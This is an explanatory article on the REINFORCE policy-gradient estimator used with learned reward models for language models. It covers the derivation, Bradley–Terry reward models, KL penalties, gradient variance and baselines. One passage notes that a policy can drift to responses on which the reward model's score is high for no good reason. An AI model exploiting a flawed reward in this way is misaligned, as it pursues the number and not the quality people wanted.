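# REINFORCE with a learned reward: how the estimator works, why its variance matters, and what reduces it

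## What is REINFORCE, and what does it mean to use it with a learned reward?

REINFORCE is an algorithm for training a system that picks its actions at random. The system takes an action, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result, and adjusts its internal settings so that actions with high rewards become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples of the right answer. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the algorithm and gave its standard analysis, with small neural networks in mind. Large language models now learn through algorithms derived from REINFORCE, and their reward often comes from a second neural network that has learned to imitate human judgement. The update formula is the same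 in both settings, but they differ in how far the reward can be trusted and whether the way it is calculated stays fixed during training.

### Policy, rollout and reward

Take a language model and the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue". The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random, appends it to the text and carries on until it draws a token that ends the answer. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response:

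$$\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\dots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})=\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over actions, and one complete sample from it is a *rollout*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set up the training of language models in these terms. The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number for the response, and the aim is to raise its average over prompts from some collection $\mathcal D$ and over the policy's own random answers:

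$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_y R(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

This average is the *expected reward*. The setting is simpler than the one in most reinforcement learning textbooks. A robot's action changes the situation in which it must act next. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model's answer, by contrast, usually doesn't affect the next prompt, and the whole answer earns one reward.

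### Why the reward cannot simply be differentiated

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to each parameter. For the sky prompt, this fails at the random draw because the parameters affect the reward only through which tokens are drawn. A small change in $\theta$ shifts the probabilities slightly, but the token drawn either stays the same, so the reward does not change, or switches to another token, so the reward jumps. The derivative along that path is therefore zero or does not exist.

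Differentiating the reward with respect to a sampled output, as if the output were continuous, can give the wrong gradient even on average. Williams pointed out that this can happen even for the simplest random unit, whose output $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reward is $y^2$. Since $y$ is always 0 or 1, the expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. The derivative of the reward with respect to $y$ is $2y$, which averages $2p$ and so matches the correct value of 1 only when $p=\tfrac12$.

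If a unit's output follows a bell curve (Gaussian), one can write it as $y=\mu+\sigma z$, with all the randomness in $z$, and differentiate through the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ as usual. But this also requires a reward with a usable derivative. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey of the general problem, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) note that the function, here the reward, may be a black box that returns only an output. A parent's verdict on an explanation of the sky, for example, provides no derivative.

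### The derivation

The probability of each response does vary smoothly with $\theta$, and REINFORCE works with that. Fix one prompt and write the expected reward as a sum over every possible response:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Once $y$ is fixed, the reward does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient (the vector of derivatives with respect to all the parameters) falls on the probability alone:

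$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks the model writes just 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and that already allows about $10^{113}$ responses. Sampling would help if the sum were an average under the policy, which it is not yet, because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is not a probability. The log-derivative identity repairs this. By the chain rule,

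$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta .$$

Substituting puts the probability back in front:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the *score*. It is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of the reward times the score, so we can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy.

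The identity is easy to check in a toy case. Suppose the model has only two answers to the sky prompt, one clear and one muddled, and a single parameter $w$ sets the probability of the clear one at $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The score is $1-p$ for the clear answer and $-p$ for the muddled one. If the clear answer gets a reward of 1 and the muddled one gets 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)$. The REINFORCE update is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is also $p(1-p)$.

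The formula for the reward appears nowhere in the estimate. Only its value on the sampled response does, so a person, a program or another neural network can supply it. The whole algorithm is a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of $N$ prompts, and sample a response to each from the current policy.
2. Obtain the reward $R_i$ of each response.
3. Compute each score by ordinary backpropagation through the policy's log-probabilities.
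4. Update $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
5. Throw the batch away and start again with the new policy.

The last step matters because the expectation is over the current policy's responses, and after the update, the old batch comes from a slightly different policy. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many batches. But the estimate from a single batch can be far from that average, and this variance causes most of the method's problems.

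### Several steps, and rewards that came too early

Many problems hand out rewards along the way. A game-playing program sees a state $s_0$, takes an action $a_0$, collects a reward $r_0$, lands in a new state $s_1$, and so on to some last step $T$. The probability of the whole rollout $\tau$ then mixes the policy's choices with the game's own behaviour:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

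where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ the rule, possibly random, by which one state follows another. Lambert works through what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and of all its terms only the policy's contain $\theta$. The starting distribution and the transition rule disappear on differentiation, so the learner never needs to know them:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_t .$$

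This formula multiplies every action's score by the total reward, including rewards that arrived before the action took place. Those cannot have been the action's doing, and one can drop them without changing the average. Take a reward $r_k$ from a step $k$ earlier than $t$. By the time the policy chooses $a_t$, that reward is already a fixed number, so it comes out of the average over $a_t$ and leaves the average score behind:

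$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average score is zero, and so is the contribution of every past reward. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k .$$

The quantity $G_t$ is called the *reward-to-go*, or the return from step $t$. Leaving out the rewards from before step $t$ removes terms that could only add noise. In 1992, Williams remarked that when rewards depend only on earlier events there is "a potentially better way" to assign credit, which he sketched in a sentence without giving the details.

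A language model fits the multi-step form if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. But when the only reward comes at the end of the answer, there are no past rewards to drop, so every token in a good explanation of the sky gets the same credit, including the clumsy ones. Williams studied episodes with a single reward at the end and reported that learning was especially slow, because the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward.

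### What Williams proved

The name is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the rule for changing a single weight $w_{ij}$ of the network:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,(r-b_{ij})\,e_{ij}.$$

The nonnegative factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is the step size, and the characteristic eligibility $e_{ij}$ is the score for that weight. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline $b_{ij}$. The baseline is used to reduce noise and must not depend on the action just sampled. Setting it to zero gives the plain version above.

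Williams's first theorem is that the average update's inner product with the gradient of expected reward is never negative, so on average the weights move in a direction that raises expected reward or leaves it level. This holds because each weight's average update is its step size times the partial derivative of expected reward with respect to that weight, which makes the inner product a sum of squares with nonnegative coefficients. If all the step sizes are positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If they are all equal, the average update is the step size times the gradient. A second theorem extends the result to episodes with one reward at the end.

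Both theorems describe only the average step, and Williams had no general theory of convergence. He wrote that "there need be no such convergence" to a local maximum, though one might expect it. In his simulations, the algorithm was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and success often depended on choosing the reward function carefully, because some of the obvious choices had severe false maxima.

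It can also settle permanently on the wrong answer. In the toy model, suppose both rewards are raised by 1, so that the clear answer earns 2 and the muddled one 1. The average update is still $p(1-p)$, but a muddled draw, which previously left $w$ unchanged, now moves it by $-p$ and makes the muddled answer more likely next time. A run of muddled draws can therefore make the clear answer so unlikely that the policy hardly ever samples it and has little chance to recover. Williams compared this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers, which usually ends at the correct barrier but sometimes at the other. He conjectured that the probability of such failures is typically "comfortably small" and depends on the baseline.

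Williams (1992) also assumed that the process generating the rewards does not change over time, a condition that is important whenever the reward is learned. Without it, he noted, the expected reward may depend on the time step and the system's history as well as its weights, so the algorithm has no single fixed function to maximize.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

There is no formula for rating explanations of the sky, and paying a person to rate each of the thousands or millions of responses used in training would cost far too much. A *reward model* rates the responses instead. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that produces a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters.

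The learned reward is trained mostly on comparisons, because people find them easier to give than absolute ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings of text. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in synthetic tests.

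To get from comparisons to numbers, both teams used the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 or an extension of it. The model gives each item a hidden strength and sets its chance of winning a comparison at its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}} .$$

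Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, that amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

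The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so confident mistakes are penalized most. People also sometimes choose wrongly by accident, even when the right choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to the sky prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. This is a problem for REINFORCE because the plain update multiplies the score by the reward itself, and an added constant can change individual steps, as the toy model showed. Practitioners therefore set the zero point themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models,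 shifted the reward model so that answers written by labelers had an average reward of zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and constant spread.

A reward model is reliable, at best, on text like the text it learned from. A policy that chases its output can wander off to responses on which the number is high for no good reason. The usual guard is a charge for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

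$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy puts weight on text that the reference model finds improbable. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. In practice one subtracts the penalty from the reward, response by response:

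$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

This reward depends on $\theta$, whereas the derivation above assumed that it did not. The estimator still holds because differentiating the extra term yields $-\beta$ times the average score, which is zero. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked the labelers to judge. Implementations commonly spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's output at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Reward-to-go then differs from the total reward, because it excludes the penalties on earlier tokens.

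Lambert derives the policy that solves the penalised problem exactly:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reference model gives the clear and the muddled answer with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the clear answer 73 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and almost always at $\beta=0.1$. A constant added to both rewards cancels out, so the reward's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the best policy, although it does affect the individual steps towards it.

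### A rule, a frozen model or a loop

Where the reward comes from, and whether it changes during training, divides the uses of REINFORCE into three cases.

In the simplest case, a fixed rule determines the reward. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, runs code against its tests, or reads the score from a game. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek R1 is a well-known reasoning model trained this way. The rule doesn't change during training, so Williams's assumption holds. Lambert observes that many developers who use this method have turned off the KL penalty entirely.

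A frozen reward model is the classic arrangement for human preferences. The InstructGPT developers fitted a reward model to human comparisons on 33,000 prompts and then, by Lambert's account, optimised the policy against it on 31,000, using a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE. The reward function is again fixed, so the mathematics still holds, but only for $r_\phi$. The average step raises the network's score, and whether people would like the answers better is a separate, empirical question.

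In a *reward-learning loop*, the policy trains against a reward model that is still learning from the policy's new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: they trained the policy as it acted, had people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and refitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for text but updated the reward model less often, retraining it 19 times during a run. They retrained it because a policy that has moved far from its starting point produces text unlike anything in the original comparisons. Retraining helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where labelers preferred the resulting policy to the frozen-reward version 71 percent of the time, but it made no real difference for simple changes of style.

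Current versions repeat the loop much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both networks after every batch of 64 prompts. They update the policy with a variant of REINFORCE in which the score's multiplier starts from the predicted probability that a response beats a rival response, minus one half. That quantity depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the reward's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the updates.

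Williams's assumption also doesn't hold in this loop. On average, each step still goes in a direction that increases expected reward under the current reward model, but the next refit changes that model. Christiano and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and chose policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, partly because they wanted algorithms that could handle a changing reward. They based that judgement on experience with similar problems rather than on a theorem.

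## Why is the REINFORCE gradient so noisy?

REINFORCE estimates vary from batch to batch because each one multiplies rewards by scores, and either factor can be large for reasons unrelated to which action is better.

### The variance formula

Write $\hat g=R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the estimate from one sample and $g$ for the true gradient. The variance, summed over all the parameters, is

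$$V=\mathbb E\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\mathbb E\big[R^2\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2 .$$

The reward is squared in $V$, so its overall size affects the variance, whereas $g$ depends only on differences between rewards. Averaging $N$ independent samples reduces the variance to $V/N$. The typical error, or standard error, is $\sqrt{V/N}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

An error of a given size does more harm when the gradient is short. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, therefore use the *noise scale* $\nu=V/\|g\|^2$, which is the number of samples at which the standard error equals the length of the gradient. For an unbiased estimator, their approximation for the average cosine similarity between a batch estimate and the true gradient is

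$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(\hat g_N,g)\big]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of $\nu$ samples gives a similarity of about 0.71, and a batch a hundredth of that size gives 0.10. Wei and colleagues checked the general form of this formula in two simulated control tasks, using about two million trajectories to establish the true gradient. They found median errors of 0.003 and 0.015.

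### A worked example

The toy policy from earlier has two actions and picks action 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=0$ the two actions are equally likely, and their scores are $0.5$ and $-0.5$. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 0. In the second column of figures, both rewards are 10 higher.

| | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after action 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 |
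| Estimate after action 2 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 |
| Gradient (the average) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 5.25² ≈ 27.56 |
| Samples until the standard error equals the gradient | 1 | 441 |

With two equally likely outcomes, each lies half the gap away from the average, so the variance is the square of half the gap. The last row divides the variance by the squared gradient, which gives 27.5625/0.0625 = 441 for the larger rewards. With those rewards, the gradient estimate from a batch of 100 samples points the wrong way about 31 percent of the time, and the estimate from a batch of 441 still does so about 15 percent of the time.

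The added 10 pushes the policy towards whichever action was sampled, and these pushes cancel only if both actions are sampled equally often, which rarely happens in a finite batch. Subtracting a baseline can remove this constant. The remaining sources of noise are harder to remove.

### Long rollouts and shared credit

The score of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' scores. Because each of these averages zero given the text so far, they are uncorrelated, and their expected squared lengths simply add up. Write $s_t$ for the score of token $t$. If $C$ bounds the expected squared length for one token and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

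$$V\le\mathbb E\,\|s_1+\dots+s_T\|^2=\mathbb E\,\|s_1\|^2+\dots+\mathbb E\,\|s_T\|^2\le C\,T .$$

The standard bound grows in proportion to the length $T$. When rewards accumulate at every step, the total reward can also grow with $T$, and the bound then grows as $T^3$.

Wei and colleagues measured this growth in two control tasks with a single bounded reward at the end. As episodes lengthened 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold for a pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (from 144 to 4,032). They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of REINFORCE that subtracts from each reward the average reward of a group of rollouts from the same start. This cancels any constant in the reward, so a constant can't explain the increase.

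Sharing one final reward among all the actions also adds noise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) points out that a correct step can precede a mistake, so the same action can get full reward in one rollout and none in the next. Other actions barely affect the outcome. For example, a coding agent inspecting a test failure may rerun every test or only the failing one, with almost no effect on whether it fixes the bug. The reward times the score of such a choice averages close to zero, but it is usually nonzero in any one rollout.

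Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, isolated this effect in an artificial maze, with a small transformer as the policy. They kept the number of real decisions fixed, inserted routine choices between them, and compared the usual shared credit with a separate advantage for each step, computed from exact expected rewards. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's standard deviation. Separate advantages made this ratio 2.30 times higher with no routine steps and 17.41 times higher with fifty for every decision. The ratio grows only with the square root of the number of samples, so shared credit would need about 300 times as many samples to match separate advantages in the fifty-step case.

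The effect on training time was much smaller. With fifty routine steps per decision, training with shared credit took about twice as many updates to reach the target reward. However, these runs used estimates of the per-step values from extra rollouts, and the estimates are less accurate than the exact values.

### Rare success

Return to rewards of 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the rewarded action. The gradient is $p(1-p)$, the variance is $p(1-p)^3$, and so

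$$\nu=\frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This is 1 for a success rate of one half, 99 for a rate of 1 percent, and 999 for one in a thousand. A batch much smaller than $1/p$ usually contains no success, so every reward is zero and the policy does not change. Multi-step problems reach such rates quickly. If a problem has ten steps, each with an even chance of going right, all ten go right in one of 1,024 attempts on average. For such chained problems, *h1* (2025) derives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to the number of samples times the probability of success.

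*SPEED-RL* (2025) notes that a prompt the model always solves or never solves has a gradient of exactly zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

### Randomness outside the policy

Suppose a coin toss, unrelated to the action, adds 10 to the reward or subtracts 10. With rewards of 1 and 0 and two equally likely actions, the expected gradient is still 0.25, but the variance rises by 0.25 × 100 to about 25.06. This is nearly as high as with the constant, and subtracting a fixed number won't help because the coin toss's effect changes sign.

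Queueing networks have a lot of such randomness, since arrivals and service times vary whatever the controller does. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) compared REINFORCE with a method that differentiates through the simulator itself. Across 10,080 parameter settings, that method's estimates from one trajectory were consistently much closer to the true gradient than REINFORCE's estimates from 1,000.

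When a language model answers single prompts, much of the outside randomness lies in which prompts enter the batch. Eight answers to one prompt are not eight independent samples of the whole task. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the variance of a batch of $B$ responses, $m$ per prompt, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac1B\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac mB\,\Sigma_{\text{between}} .$$

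The first part comes from different answers to the same prompt, and the second from differences between prompts. In a test of the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with the same precomputed baselines in both conditions, eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of $B$ prompts. The difference was larger when the prompts covered several subjects than when they were all mathematics.

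### Policies that are almost certain

REINFORCE works by comparing the actions that a policy tries, so it has little to compare when the policy nearly always takes the same action. In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, the noise scale is $(11-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which rises from 441 at $p=0.5$ to about 10,100 at $p=0.99$. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as the policy gets closer to always choosing the better action.

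Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the same ratio exactly for simple control problems in which the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions. When that noise is small, the ratio for a one-step linear system grows in proportion to the variance of the starting states divided by the variance of the actions. The best policy in their linear systems has no action noise, so the ratio can grow without limit as training approaches that policy. If the controlled system is unstable, the gradient estimate's variance can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the penalties grow with the states. The linear bound above does not apply there because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

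### What the noise does to training

Noise forces the learner to take small steps. Suppose $L$ bounds the curvature of the expected reward. A step of size $\alpha$ along the estimated gradient then improves the expected reward, on average, by at least

$$\alpha\|g\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big(\|g\|^2+\frac VN\Big),\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{L\,(1+\nu/N)} .$$

At a noise scale of 441, the best step from a single sample is 1/442 the size of the best step along the exact gradient. With 441 samples, it is half the size of the exact-gradient step. A learner must therefore choose between many small steps and fewer, larger steps that each use a large batch.

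Steps that are too large make the policy more likely to settle on the wrong action. With rewards of 11 and 10 again, one sample per update, and a step size of 0.5, a first draw of action 2 lowers $w$ from 0 to −2.5 and the probability of action 1 from 50 percent to 7.6 percent. Each further draw of action 2 lowers that probability again. There is then about a 30 percent chance that none of the next 1,000 draws is action 1.

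In a small nonlinear control problem, Han and Yang found that one inaccurate update near the optimum reduced the policy's action noise, which made later gradient estimates even noisier, and performance collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse. Using the exact gradient prevented it, which is good evidence that sampling noise was the cause in that system. The evidence for language-model agents is less direct. Jiang and colleagues found that GRPO trained steadily on short interactions and became unstable as they grew longer, but longer interactions differ in more than their gradient noise.

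### How accurate are the gradients in practice?

The best-known measurements predate the use of these methods on reasoning models. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two policy-gradient methods that limit how far each update moves the policy, on simulated walking and hopping robots. They froze the policy at several points in training, estimated its gradient ten times from fresh rollouts, and compared the estimates with one another and with a reference gradient from ten million state–action pairs. An ordinary update used about 2,000 pairs, drawn from far fewer independent trajectories.

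At that sample size, the estimates agreed poorly with the reference, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training. Yet the robots kept improving. This may be partly because errors in different directions partly cancel over many small steps, while even a weak signal adds up. Ilyas and colleagues regarded the effect of gradient quality on learning as largely unexplored.

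A later paper, *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), applied the same method to robots with different action spaces, again with ten million samples for the reference. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the configurations that learned better had worse gradient estimates. This shows that gradient accuracy alone is a poor predictor of performance across set-ups. It does not show that noise is harmless, because changing the action space also changes the problem.

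Direct measurements on language models are recent. *GradAlign* (2026) compares gradients from training problems with those from validation problems to choose useful training data. It calculated these similarities twice for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with fresh responses each time. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the mean squared error of GRPO-type gradients at four checkpoints on each of four datasets. With the total number of responses fixed, the error at some checkpoints depended heavily on how many responses shared a prompt.

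Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, inferred the noise from the length of the gradient while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is $\|g\|^2+V/N$, so the length barely changes with batch size if the signal dominates and falls as $1/\sqrt N$, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, if noise dominates. The measured slope was −0.468 between 512 and 8,192 responses per update. The decline slowed clearly only at the largest batches. Doubling from 16,384 to 32,768 responses multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with 0.707 for pure noise. That implies a noise scale of about 30,000 responses, but the estimate is rough because the lengths come from separate training runs whose policies were not identical.

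The learning curves are consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and counted the updates needed to reach 77 percent on competition problems. Batches of 1,024 responses took 120 updates and batches of 8,192 took 15, so both used the same total number of responses. Batches of 16,384 took 12 updates and used 60 percent more responses in total, so averaging over more responses had lost most of its benefit.

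## How much does subtracting a baseline help, and which baseline is best?

Averaging over more samples reduces the noise in a REINFORCE estimate slowly and at considerable cost. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in every single sample and often costs very little. The learner chooses a number $b$ and updates with

$$\hat g_b=(R-b)\,s,\qquad s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The difference $R-b$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the response did than expected. A sampled response now becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds the baseline.

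### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

The average update is $\mathbb E[R\,s]-\mathbb E[b\,s]$. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, it comes out of the second average and leaves the average score, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb E[b\,s]=b\,\mathbb E[s]=0 .$$

The rewards from before an action dropped out of the multi-step formula for the same reason. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the precise condition, which is that $b$ must be independent of $y$ given the prompt. $b$ may still be random, and it may depend on the prompt, earlier batches or other responses to the same prompt.

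The proof fails if the baseline depends on the response itself. Then $b(y)$ stays inside the average, and

$$\mathbb E[b(y)\,s]=\sum_y b(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is generally not zero. It is the gradient of the policy's average baseline, with the value $b(y)$ of each response held fixed. The policy therefore learns to maximise $R-b(y)$ instead of $R$. In the extreme case $b(y)=R$, every update is zero and the policy learns nothing.

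### The baseline with the least variance

Since the baseline does not change the true gradient $g$, the variance is

$$V(b)=\mathbb E\big[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2 ,$$

a quadratic in $b$. Setting its derivative, $-2\,\mathbb E[(R-b)\|s\|^2]$, to zero gives the best constant:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big]},\qquad V(b^*+d)=V(b^*)+d^2\,\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big].$$

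The baseline that minimizes variance is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with larger score vectors $s$. A baseline that is too high or too low by $d$ adds $d^2\,\mathbb E[\|s\|^2]$ to the variance. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this result for baselines that vary with the state. In a longer 2004 paper, Greensmith and colleagues classed baselines as control variates, a standard tool for making random estimates less noisy.

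Take the policy with two actions and rewards of 11 and 10 again, at a point in training where it picks the better action with probability 0.9. The scores are 0.1 and −0.9, and both the gradient and the average squared score are 0.09. The best constant is

$$b^*=\frac{0.9\times 11\times 0.1^2+0.1\times 10\times 0.9^2}{0.09}=10.1 .$$

| Baseline | Update after action 1 | Update after action 2 | Variance | Samples until the standard error equals the gradient |
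|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | −9 | 9.18 | 1,133 |
| Reward of the likelier action (11) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.073 | 9 |
| Mean reward (10.9) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.058 | 7 |
| $b^*$ (10.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | Every sample is exact |

Subtracting the mean reward already removes 99.4 percent of the variance. The remaining 0.058 is $0.8^2\times 0.09$, because the mean reward is 0.8 higher than $b^*$, the best constant. $b^*$ is close to the reward of the rarer action because that action has the larger score. Subtracting $b^*$ reduces the variance to zero here only because there are two possible updates, and one number is enough to make them equal. With more actions, or with randomness outside the policy, some variance usually remains.

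Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the two-action result to Peter Dayan, who published it in 1990. His formula weights each action's reward by the other action's probability, here $0.1\times 11+0.9\times 10$. Richard Sutton had proposed the mean reward as the baseline in 1984 on intuitive grounds, and Williams wrote in 1992 that he had found no basis for choosing among baselines.

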